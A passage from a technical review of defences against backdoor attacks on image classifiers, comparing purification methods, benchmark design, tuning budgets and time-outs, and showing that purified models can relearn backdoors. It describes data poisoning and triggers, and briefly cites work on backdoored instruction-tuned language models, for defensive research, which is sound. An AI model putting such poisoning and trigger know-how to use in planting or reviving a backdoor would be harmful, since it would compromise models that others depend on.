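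The number of passes also explains much of the difference in speed. The times in the NFT and FIP papers work out at 0.24 seconds per pass for ANP and 0.42 for fast FIP, with the same number of images and the same type of GPU. ANP is faster per pass but slower overall because its schedule is ten times as long. If it worked after 100 passes, it would take about 24 seconds, as long as FIP with its decomposition. The times of full runs alone don't show whether 100 passes would be enough.

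### The inventor's settings or equal cost

Using each inventor's own settings makes sense because methods need different schedules, and the inventor has presumably found one that works. Stopping ANP after 50 passes, the number FIP uses, might leave most of its masks above the pruning threshold, and the result would be poor evidence about the version that people download.

A defender has only one clean set, and someone with 500 images cannot use a result that required 2,500. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reducing the clean set from 2,500 images to 500 raised I-BAU's ASR against SSBA from 2.89% to 17.73%. A comparison with unequal data can show that each method works under conditions that suit it, but not which one this defender should choose.

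The defender's budget is better measured in seconds on the same machine than in passes over the clean images, because a pass takes some defences much longer than others. In the NFT paper's timings, one pass took I-BAU nearly eight times as long as ANP.

There is a strong case for giving every defence the same clean images, because a defender can't get more of them by waiting longer. Song and colleagues did this within each repetition of their experiment, using a clean subset of 5% of the training data. For computing time, a common limit is more sensible than a common schedule, because each method can then use the time as its inventor intended. Results at several limits show which methods need longer.

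Experiments with plain fine-tuning need some limit on the defender's budget, because the method can produce almost any ASR depending on how much time and accuracy the defender will give up. A defender who fine-tunes for long enough, with a high enough learning rate, will eventually overwrite nearly everything the model learned before. This amounts to retraining if the defender has the full clean training set. With only 500 images, it produces a model that has learned mostly from those images and classifies others poorly. Fine-tuning at a very low learning rate leaves the model and its backdoor almost unchanged.

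*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which tests an attack on ImageNet, lets a defence reduce clean accuracy by at most 2%. Staying within this limit meant deleting a smaller share of neurons during fine-pruning. The paper also found that allowing a larger loss would weaken the backdoor further. Without such a limit, the attack success rate reported for fine-tuning mostly reflects how much clean accuracy the researcher chose to give up.

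### Choosing settings without the trigger

Most defences require someone to choose a threshold, a penalty strength or a stopping point. Suppose a researcher runs ANP with ten pruning thresholds, measures the ASR for each and reports the best result. That result shows what the best threshold can do, but a defender without triggered images has no way of knowing which one it is.

Song and colleagues use the measured attack success rate to select successful repairs because they want to study how those repairs affect accuracy. The same selection would be misleading in a study of how often a defence succeeds in practice.

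In the NFT paper, LIRA's ASR ranged from 1.53% to 5.23% across nine combinations of two settings, with an average of 3.8%. The paper's main comparison reports the lowest of these. The combination that produced it also gave the highest clean accuracy, 90.57%, so in principle a defender could have found it without the trigger. In practice, a defender measuring accuracy on 500 images might have missed it, because the next best combination was only 0.6 points less accurate and the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

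One way to choose a defence's settings with clean data alone is to make the defence as strong as possible without exceeding a fixed loss of accuracy, as fine-pruning does. This avoids the bias towards gentle settings that comes from maximising accuracy, but it needs enough held-out images to measure the loss. With 100 images, the standard error at 90% accuracy is three percentage points, which is too large to enforce a two-point limit.

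The defender can also choose a defence's settings by testing them on a known backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the defender plants a BadNets backdoor in the model by fine-tuning it on trusted data, then chooses the settings that best remove that backdoor. The defender can measure the backdoor's ASR because they know its trigger. The study tried more than 20 settings for each defence on each dataset. At the running times in the FIP and NFT papers, 20 runs would take about 8 minutes for FIP and 39 for ANP.

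With this method, settings chosen for one trigger may fail on another. For example, the version of NFT that used CutMix worked against BadNets but not against Blended. Planting several kinds of trigger would reduce this risk but multiply the number of runs.

Defences that filter data or screen inputs use a simpler rule. They calculate a score for each clean image and set the threshold at

$$\tau = \mu + k\sigma$$

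or a similar value, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. The constant $k$ sets how unusual an image must be before the defence rejects it. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) describes one filtering method that sets its threshold from these two statistics. Other methods assume an upper limit on the poisoning rate, which a defender seldom knows. A pruning defence could apply the same rule to neurons, deleting those with unusual scores on clean images.

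A single threshold for every attack can still depend on triggered images, depending on how it was chosen. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), a study of input screening, tested thresholds estimated from a few clean images, a threshold calculated from a list of attacks and a fixed value of 1. Calculating a threshold from known attacks requires triggered images in advance, even if the defender never sees them. Many published default settings also depend on triggered images, since inventors usually test them on known attacks.

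*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) raises a similar objection to defences for text. It calls tuning on known poisoned models a supervised setting, which gives the defender information about the attack. It also points out that a defender with known clean models for tuning might not need the defence, because they could use one of those models.

### Default settings or equal tuning

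Running every defence at its published settings takes little compute and reproduces what many users would do. It favours defences whose defaults happen to suit the dataset, but also those that work over a wide range of settings. That robustness helps a defender who can't measure ASR. Abad and colleagues list developing methods that are insensitive to their settings as an open challenge.

An equal tuning budget can be set in trials or in time, and each choice favours different defences. A fixed number of trials favours methods with few settings. Twenty trials can test 20 values of one setting, but they can't cover all 27 combinations of three values for each of three settings. A fixed number of trials also favours slow methods, because a long trial counts the same as a short one. A fixed amount of time favours fast methods. At the published times, an hour would allow about 147 runs of FIP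 and 30 of ANP.

If a fraction $q$ of all settings works, the chance that at least one of $k$ random trials works is $1-(1-q)^k$. For $q = 10\%$, this is 41% with five trials and 88% with 20. An inventor who tries 20 settings for a new method and five for each rival therefore gives the new method a large advantage. However, extra trials help a defender only if the defender can tell which one worked.

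Tuning a defence's settings can fail to improve it. For fine-tuning and fine-pruning, *Universal Backdoor Attacks* found no significant improvement over the settings that Lukas and Kerschbaum had published. This suggests that default settings can be adequate when they come from work on the same dataset, in this case ImageNet.

Tuning every defence equally also takes a lot of GPU time. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took 170 days of GPU time. Repeating each with 20 settings could take up to 3,400 days on one GPU. This is one reason large comparisons tend to use default settings.

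### Time to reach a target

Benchmarks of training speed avoid some of these problems by setting a target result and measuring the time taken to reach it. DAWNBench, a competition launched by Stanford researchers in 2017, ranked training programs by how long they took to reach a set accuracy, such as 94% on CIFAR-10. AlgoPerf, a later benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also fixes the hardware and controls tuning. Each entry either gets a limited number of tuning trials or has all its tuning counted in the measured time.

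A similar score for purification would be the earliest time at which the model meets two conditions:

$$T = \min\{t : \mathrm{ASR}(t) \le a \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{ACC}(t) \ge \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}} - c\}$$

Here $a$ is the highest acceptable ASR and $c$ is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. A defence that never meets both conditions has no purification time, so a comparison must also report how many attacks each defence failed to remove. Averaging only the successful runs would make a defence look faster if it failed on the slow cases.

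A defender can't stop when the attack success rate reaches a target, as someone training an ordinary model can with accuracy, because measuring it requires triggered images that the defender doesn't have. The clock should therefore run until the defence stops by its own rule, and the judges should test the resulting model with triggered images only after that.

The same approach works for clean images. In Karim and colleagues' BadNets experiment, these were the smallest clean sets that met each limit on ASR:

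| Highest acceptable ASR | ANP | FT-SAM | FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 images | 50 images | 10 images |
| 5% | 350 images | 350 images | 100 images |
| 3% | 500 images | not reached | 350 images |

FT-SAM needs half as many images as ANP at the 10% limit and the same number at 5%, but it does not meet the 3% limit even with 500 images. If the ANP column belongs to another defence, this comparison applies to that defence instead. The ranking can therefore depend on the limit chosen, so benchmark designers should set the limit before anyone runs the defences.

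Time limits can have the same effect. Suppose, for example, that two defences purify the same CIFAR-10 model, which starts with an ASR of 100%, and both reduce clean accuracy by two points. The light defence fine-tunes a few weights. The search-based defence spends a minute looking for possible triggers before it changes the model.

| Time limit | ASR left by the light defence | ASR left by the search-based defence |
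|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 8% | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 7% | 45% |
| 5 minutes | 6% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 1% |

The light defence gives a lower ASR than the search-based defence when purification is limited to one or two minutes, but a higher ASR when the limit is five minutes or more. It reaches an ASR of 10% within a minute, while the search-based defence takes between two and five minutes. Only the search-based defence reaches 5%.

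Tuning time changes the budget at which the light and search-based defences swap ranks. If the search-based defence needs four five-minute trials to find a good setting and the light one works at its defaults, a defender with ten minutes should choose the light one, even though the search-based defence has the lower ASR at that limit in the table.

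## Independent re-runs of many defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually compare it with only a few others, and they have a reason to favour their own. Three larger studies have re-run many published defences, each using one codebase and the same test conditions throughout. These studies are only partly independent, because BackdoorBench's first author, Baoyuan Wu, helped to invent FT-SAM and NPD, and four members of Abad and colleagues' team helped to invent BAN, which the team tested. But none of the three studies introduces a new defence that has to outperform the others.

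### How BackdoorBench works

Wu and colleagues started BackdoorBench because researchers were testing new methods against few older ones, on few models and datasets. The 2022 version ran eight attacks against nine defences, and also with no defence, at five poisoning rates on five network designs and four datasets. This gave 8,000 results, 800 of them for undefended models. According to Dunnett and colleagues, only four of the nine defences remove a backdoor from a trained model. Plain fine-tuning would be a fifth, but they appear not to count it.

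The 2024 expansion contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four network designs, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. They report 11,492 results. Testing every combination would have produced 15,360, so at least a quarter are missing. Some of the gaps were probably unavoidable, because ANP and two other pruning methods use batch normalisation layers, which two of the designs don't have.

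In every experiment, the attack code produces a backdoored model, and each purification method receives that same model, usually with a small set of clean data. For fine-tuning and the methods built on it, this set is 5% of the training data. Anyone can download the models and test a new defence on the same ones used for earlier defences, which removes one of the main reasons why inventors report different results.

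To treat all attacks and defences alike, BackdoorBench trained every network in the most basic way, which left some of them poor classifiers. In 2022, EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack. BackdoorBench also left out methods that have many settings or give unstable results, because they are hard to reproduce, so it provides little evidence of how often published defences fail when someone else runs them.

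### What BackdoorBench found

Wu and colleagues (2022) report that most defences other than ANP failed to remove backdoors from a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Earlier in the same paper, they report that most defences kept this network's clean accuracy close to that of the undefended model at the same poisoning rate, and they take this as a sign that most defences reduce the backdoor without much harm to accuracy. Clean accuracy does not measure ASR, so the later statement, which is about ASR, is the better guide to how well the defences removed backdoors.

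In the 2024 results, the share of triggered images assigned to neither the correct class nor the target class rose with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues conclude that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more classes to choose from. Ordinary errors explain part of the pattern, since Tiny ImageNet models misclassify about 42% of images even without a backdoor. But such errors can't explain all of it, because the GTSRB models are more accurate than the CIFAR-10 models and still misclassify more triggered images in this way.

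Most defences scored well on DER, the combined score, against BadNets and poorly against Blended on all four datasets. DER was also much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three. Weaker attacks on Tiny ImageNet could explain some of this difference, since the highest possible DER depends on the starting ASR.

The most surprising result is that for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, the ASR left on CIFAR-10 typically rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. One would expect a backdoor to be harder to remove when the attacker has altered more images. Wu and colleagues looked for the reason in a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean set correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed them more.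 Similarly, with the same threshold, ANP deleted 328 neurons from a model attacked with SIG at 5% and 466 at 10%.

This conflicts with the FIP paper, in which Karim and colleagues write that fine-pruning works at poisoning rates below 5% but struggles at the higher rates they used. Both teams used CIFAR-10 and the same type of network, so the most likely explanation is a difference in settings or choice of attacks. Either way, a ranking of defences at one poisoning rate may not hold at another.

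BackdoorBench doesn't rank defences by speed. The main results in both versions of the paper show which defences left a low ASR under common conditions, but they don't include running times. Both versions leave computational complexity to a supplement.

Dunnett and colleagues ran an even larger comparison in 2024, with 122,236 experiments on 16 purification methods, eight attacks and three datasets. Performance varied considerably between conditions, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. New methods nearly always perform best in the papers that introduce them, and unequal tuning could explain this discrepancy.

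### The experiments of Abad and colleagues

Abad and colleagues did measure time. They tested 16 defences with public code on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full thousand-class ImageNet, using the default settings in each defence's official code. The networks were ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (whose trigger is a perturbation that fools the network on almost any image) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and the team also ran the defences on models with no backdoor.

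The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average. This total leaves out time-outs, failed attempts and two of the methods for detecting backdoors.

Only a few of the 16 defences purify a finished model, mainly NAD and I-BAU. Metasift picks a clean subset out of poisoned training data before training starts. ABL, PDB and TR (Trap and Replace) change the training procedure, and BadExpert screens inputs. These methods require different things from the defender, so their results show which approaches work on a large dataset but don't rank purification methods.

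### Running times and time-outs

Abad and colleagues plot the average times on a logarithmic scale, so the distance from one minute to ten minutes is the same as the distance from one hour to ten hours. Readers can easily see which defences are far slower than others, but differences of 20% or 30% are hard to see.

Some of the gaps arise because a method that changes training has to train a whole network, while a purification method starts from a finished one. The team also ran CIFAR-100 and ImageNet mainly on the Dutch national supercomputer and MNIST on another cluster, so a defence's times on MNIST and ImageNet don't show exactly how its running time grows with the dataset.

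Some defences ran faster on models without a backdoor and others ran slower, while three of the methods that work during training took about the same time. Abad and colleagues suggest that the times differ because some defences run until they converge, or make extra checks when they find nothing suspicious. For a company that purifies every model it downloads, the time on a clean model is the better estimate of how long purification will take, but developers of defences usually publish times for backdoored models.

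PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering produced results on CIFAR-100 but did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet. Other ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

The way a ranking counts time-outs can decide which defence wins. Suppose defence A takes one hour on each of two datasets and times out after ten hours on a third, while defence B takes three hours on all three. If the time-out is left out, A averages one hour and looks three times as fast as B. If it counts as ten hours, A averages four hours and B wins. Four hours still underestimates A's average, because the third run would have taken more than ten hours, by an unknown amount. Contests between programs that solve logic problems often count a time-out as twice the limit, which would give A an average of just over seven hours.

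Excluding runs that time out is the worst option, because it makes a defence look faster when it fails on the hardest cases. Counting each of these runs as taking the time limit, or twice the limit, is better, but the penalty is arbitrary. The clearest report would give both the number of runs that finished and their average time.

A time-out should also count in the ASR. When purification doesn't finish, the defender still has the original model, with its backdoor and its accuracy unchanged. The run should therefore get the scores of an undefended model, including a DER of 50%. A defence that works during training, however, leaves the defender with no model if it times out.

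Whether a time limit is reasonable also depends on how long retraining would take. Ten hours is very long for a CIFAR-10 model that anyone with the full clean training set could retrain in seconds. For a large ImageNet model, a defence that needs 12 hours might still be much faster than retraining.

### ASR and accuracy on larger datasets

The table gives averages over attacks and network designs. The accuracy columns are for models with no backdoor, so any loss comes from the defence alone. The ASR columns are for a poisoning rate of 5%.

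| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | | 69.4% | |
| NAD | 68.3% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 25.9% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 47.5% | 70.9% | 0.5% |
| TR | 55.3% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 22.0% | none | none |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 87.9% | 78.7% | 69.0% |

Without a defence, the ASR averages about 74% on each dataset, across all five attacks on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. The ImageNet average excludes AdvDoor and Narcissus, which succeeded on fewer than 2% of triggered images. BadExpert's accuracy is higher than that of the undefended models, probably because the averages leave out failed runs and so cover different mixtures of networks.

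On ImageNet, Metasift is the only defence that removes the backdoor and keeps the accuracy. Its ASR stayed at or below 0.5% for poisoning rates up to 5% and reached 1.4% at 20%. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, its models were wrong nearly nine times out of ten, and its ASR was 68.3% at a poisoning rate of 20%. This reversal contradicts the common assumption that a defence which works on a hard dataset will also work on an easier one, and Abad and colleagues don't explain it.

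NAD is one of the two best defences on CIFAR-100 but useless on ImageNet. A thousand-class model that gives every image the same label has an accuracy of 0.1%, and its ASR is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. NAD's 50% ASR on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that half of the attacks got through. Its average ASR was also 50% on models with no backdoor, and 42.9%, or three sevenths, at the lowest poisoning rate. These simple fractions suggest that the ruined models gave every image the target label in about half of the runs.

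### The disagreement about I-BAU on ImageNet

I-BAU's ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with the FIP paper, in which Karim and colleagues report that I-BAU lowered accuracy by only about six points on average and reduced a clean model's accuracy from 77.06% to 71.85%. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, I-BAU left clean models with 1.2% accuracy, about 70 points lower.

The attacks can't explain the gap, because it is just as large when there is no attack. The network design is also unlikely to explain it, because Abad and colleagues found severe damage on all four of their designs, including ResNet-18, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 that Karim and colleagues used.

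A shortage of clean data may have contributed to the 1% accuracy. Karim and colleagues gave I-BAU 64,000 clean images, or 64 per class. A clean set of the size used for CIFAR-10 would contain only two or three images per ImageNet class. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, I-BAU kept more than 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with 50 images, so a shortage alone probably wouldn't reduce accuracy to 1%.

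The most likely explanation is I-BAU's settings. Karim and colleagues shortened its schedule from ten passes on CIFAR-10 to two on ImageNet, while Abad and colleagues kept the default settings, which a defence's inventors usually choose using small datasets. Updates that are too large or too numerous could easily ruin an ImageNet model, and I-BAU halved the accuracy of clean models even on CIFAR-100. However, when Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence on CIFAR-10, I-BAU's results hardly changed, while those of pruning methods such as ANP changed a great deal. The setting may still matter more on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes.

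Two less interesting explanations remain. The FIP paper and its sister papers print some identical columns under different names, so the moderate loss may be another defence's result. Alternatively, a fault in shared code, such as in how it prepared the images, could have made I-BAU, NAD and a third method, Reback, all collapse on clean ImageNet models. A researcher could easily test most of these explanations by running I-BAU with each set of settings on one clean ImageNet model. The test needs no attack because I-BAU failed on clean models.

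### A consistency score that rewards ruined models

Abad and colleagues also wanted to know whether a defence gives similar results on different datasets. They introduced the mean absolute difference score, or MADS. Let $A_{e,i}$ be the ASR that a defence leaves on dataset $i$ in experiment $e$, such as BadNets on a ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 1%. The mean over the $n$ datasets is

$$\bar{A}_e = \frac{A_{e,1} + A_{e,2} + \dots + A_{e,n}}{n}$$

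MADS is the average distance from that mean, over all datasets and all $m$ experiments:

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|A_{e,i}-\bar{A}_e\big|$$

A low MADS means the ASR is consistent across datasets. If a defence leaves an ASR of 0% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-100 and 30% on ImageNet, the mean is 10%, the distances are 10, 10 and 20 points, and MADS is 13.3. A defence that leaves an ASR of 90% on all three datasets has a MADS of 0, although it is far worse.

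A defence that ruins every model's accuracy can also score close to 0, because the formula doesn't include accuracy. If the resulting models never choose the target class, the ASR is 0% everywhere and so doesn't vary.

In practice, the three defences with scores near zero were TR, I-BAU and PDB. I-BAU left ImageNet models with an accuracy of 1% to 2%, and TR left them with 12% to 15%. PDB produced no ImageNet results, so its score can reflect only the other two datasets. Abad and colleagues point out all three problems, but sorting the defences by MADS would still put these three at the top.

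The score also depends on how well the attacks work before any defence. On a ResNet-18 with no defence, Blended succeeds 100% of the time on MNIST, 51.24% on CIFAR-100 and 84.67% on ImageNet. Those figures give a MADS of 18.3, so a method that did nothing would look inconsistent. A better version would use only runs in which accuracy stayed above a set minimum, and would be reported with the number of runs excluded.

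### Ten repeats of the same experiment

To see how much chance affects the results, Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 altered images. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

Some of this variation may come from the attacks rather than the defences. When Wu and colleagues repeated an attack with a different random choice of images to alter, its strength often varied widely, and the choice mattered most at low poisoning rates. Repeating each defence on a single backdoored model would separate the two sources. It would also measure the variation that matters to a defender, who has only one such model.

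Variation of this size makes rankings based on single runs unreliable. Suppose two defences leave average ASRs of 30% and 40%, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the worse defence will look better in about a third of single-run comparisons. Averaging ten runs of each reduces this to about 7%. Broad patterns are more dependable than rankings. When Wu and colleagues repeated their 2022 experiments several times, individual values fluctuated, but the way ASR changed with the poisoning rate stayed similar.

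### Are default settings fair?

Abad and colleagues used default settings instead of tuning each defence for the new dataset, and they concede that they probably underestimated several defences as a result. They argue that default settings are the only fair and realistic choice, because most inventors found their settings by experiment and give no clear way to choose them for an unknown case.

The reply is convincing for ASR but not for accuracy. A defender who runs I-BAU on an ImageNet model and gets an accuracy of 1% will notice as soon as they test it on a few clean images. They would then try smaller updates or fewer passes, or go back to the original model. The collapse of I-BAU and NAD on ImageNet is therefore good evidence that their default settings don't carry over to large datasets, but weak evidence that the methods can't work there. The same goes for Metasift on CIFAR-100.

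A high ASR is different because a defender without the trigger can't measure it. On CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 1%, NAD left an average accuracy of 64.5% and an ASR of 33.2%. Other settings might have removed more of the backdoor, but the defender would have had no sign that they were needed.

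## Further tests on purified models

A purified model can do well on the usual measures, with an attack success rate near zero and nearly all of its original clean accuracy, and still have serious faults. Researchers have found such models that give triggered images wrong labels other than the attacker's, relearn the backdoor from a handful of examples, or fail on one class of ordinary images.

### Wrong answers on triggered images

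Karim and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true label, for 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. After FIP, it was between 76% and 87% for ten of them, but 60.64% for the composite attack and 55.18% for SIG, which adds sine-wave stripes. Yet FIP had reduced SIG's ASR to 0.92% and kept clean accuracy at 86.73%, less than two percentage points below its value before purification.

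These figures are compatible because the model can choose among ten labels. Of every 1,000 striped images, it gives about 9 the attacker's label, 552 the right label and 439 some other wrong label. FIP's DER for this attack is 98.6%, but its RIR is only 76.6%.

The other defences in the paper had the same problem with SIG:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Striped images labelled correctly | Striped images given another wrong label |
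|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 0.73% | 83.38% | 57.64% | 41.63% |
| FIP | 0.92% | 86.73% | 55.18% | 43.90% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.04% | 84.18% | 53.35% | 43.61% |
| AWM | 2.12% | 83.57% | 44.51% | 53.37% |
| I-BAU | 1.37% | 83.60% | 39.46% | 59.17% |

I-BAU leaves a lower ASR than plain fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the striped images is 14 points lower. Over all 12 attacks, robust accuracy averages 76.0% for plain fine-tuning, 72.9% for AWM and 72.1% for I-BAU. If the columns are labelled correctly, which is uncertain in this group of papers, AWM and I-BAU, which both search for triggers, recover fewer correct labels than plain fine-tuning, the simplest method available.

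Some of these errors would occur without any backdoor, since FIP's model misclassifies 13% of ordinary images. The stripes themselves probably account for much of the remaining error, which is about 31 percentage points. According to Li and colleagues, the SIG trigger covers the full image, whereas a BadNets patch covers nine of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. After FIP, robust accuracy against BadNets is 86.82%, only 2.5 points below clean accuracy.

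The Blended pattern also covers the whole image, so coverage can't fully explain the result. Karim and colleagues mixed both triggers into the images at the same strength, but FIP's robust accuracy against Blended is 85.61%. Stripes may hide more of the edges and textures that a network relies on. Or the cause may be that the SIG attacker puts stripes only on images of the target class, so the model is never trained to recognise a frog or a truck behind them.

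FT-SAM and I-BAU started from the same backdoored model and ended with nearly the same clean accuracy, but FT-SAM's accuracy on the striped images was 18 percentage points higher. The stripes alone therefore cannot explain all of I-BAU's errors on these images, since at least 18 points of its error rate were avoidable.

A researcher could measure the trigger's own effect by running a model with no backdoor on the same striped images. The FIP paper doesn't include this control. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) uses a related one called triggered accuracy. It adds the trigger to every training and test image, keeps the original labels and measures how accurately a model trained on these images classifies the test set. This shows how much recognisable content the trigger leaves. If a model with no backdoor also labelled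 55% of the striped images correctly, FIP would have done as well as purification could be expected to, because anyone could cause the remaining errors by drawing stripes on an image, even without a backdoor.

### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works on the model in its current state. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) examined whether purified models had lost the backdoor or could quickly relearn it.

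The researchers tested models purified by ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. FST fine-tunes the model while moving the weights of its final layer away from their backdoored values. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The researchers then trained each purified model for five more epochs on a small set of images, nearly all of them clean, and measured the ASR again. For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger, depending on the attack. The sets for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet had 1,000 and 2,000 images respectively, and 10 to 35 images in each carried the trigger.

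For comparison, the test included models that had never had a backdoor and models that had gone through what Min and colleagues call exact purification. This method fine-tunes the model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, so only someone who knows the trigger can use it.

The table gives the average ASR before and after the extra training for models attacked at a poisoning rate of 5%. The averages cover four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets, where the fourth attack did not work reliably.

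| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 2.9% → 98.3% | | |
| FST | 0.7% → 93.9% | 0.7% → 84.5% | 1.7% → 77.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% → 92.1% | 2.7% → 58.6% | 0.7% → 61.2% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% → 87.3% | 2.2% → 90.5% | 7.1% → 87.3% |
| ANP | 1.5% → 83.9% | | |
| Exact purification | 1.3% → 2.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| No backdoor | 0.7% → 2.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% | 0.1% → 1.4% |

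All five defences had brought the ASR close to zero, but after the extra training all five models regained most of the backdoor on CIFAR-10. FST had the lowest ASR of the five before this training and the second highest after it. Four of the paper's five authors had invented FST, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. Measuring clean accuracy would not reveal the backdoor's return. When the ANP model's ASR for BadNets rose from 4.24% to 100%, its accuracy moved from 93.75% to 93.76%.

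Some defences performed much better than average against particular attacks. On the larger ResNet-50, the ASR for BadNets after I-BAU returned to only 17.94%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR for Blended after ANP rose from 0.29% to 0.82%, below the 2.77% reached by the model with no backdoor.

The practical risk depends on who trains the model next. A company that fine-tunes a purified model on images collected from the web might pick up a few poisoned ones. But Min and colleagues used five triggered images for BadNets on CIFAR-10 because ten would have significantly raised the ASR of the clean model too. An attacker who can slip in five images can probably slip in ten, so a model with no backdoor would be only a little safer. The test is therefore stronger evidence that purified models still contain part of the backdoor than that their owners face much greater danger. It also doesn't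 show that a backdoor returns when the owner trains on clean images alone, because every training set contained some triggered images.

Min and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying, because the attacker doesn't need to change the model. Making small further changes to the triggered images raised the ASR on purified CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66.13 percentage points across the five defences, but the same changes had little effect on a model with no backdoor. Changes designed for one defence worked less well on models purified by another, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

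Song and colleagues cite a similar finding by Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) that backdoors suppressed by existing defences can remain dormant and later become active again. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers the related problem of alternative triggers. An ASR measured with the attacker's own trigger does not show whether other patterns might activate the same backdoor.

### An explanation and a remedy

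Min and colleagues explain the return of the backdoor by how far purification moves the model's weights. Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ those of the purified one. The models on the straight line between them have weights

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. Measuring the ASR at several values of $t$ shows how far someone can move back towards the backdoored model before the trigger works again. For the ordinary defences, the ASR passes 20% at around the halfway point. After exact purification, it stays at or below about 2% until $t$ falls below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. On this account, most defences stop as soon as the ASR is low, at a point from which a little training can lead back.

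Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), fine-tunes the model on clean images and on images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each step it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, then applies that gradient to the current weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right)$$

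Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the distance moved back. The backdoor is stronger at the moved-back weights, so the gradient keeps pushing the model away even after the ASR at the current weights is low.

After PAM, the extra training raised the average ASR only from 2.2% to 4.6% on CIFAR-10, from 0.2% to 0.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 1.6% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The worst result on Tiny ImageNet was 14.26%, for SSBA. The paper reports a loss in clean accuracy of around two points, but its tables show this only for CIFAR-10. The loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet, about twice the loss from exact purification.

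PAM's success is stronger evidence for the explanation than the measurements along the line, because PAM changes the supposed cause and the effect changes too. The reconstructed triggers PAM uses don't seem to explain the improvement on their own, since BTI-DBF uses them as well and its models relearned the backdoor. When Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF's images with sharpness-aware minimisation, the ASR still returned to between 92% and 100% for all four attacks.

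The ASR after the extra training depends on $\rho$. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, it was 33.29% with $\rho = 0.1$, 2.69% with 0.5 and 0.30% with 0.9. Clean accuracy, measured before the extra training, fell from 94.03% to 91.99% as $\rho$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose it this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%. For Blended, the largest tested value within that limit is 0.7, which gives an ASR of 2.62% after the extra training, so in this case a defender could have found a good setting without the trigger.

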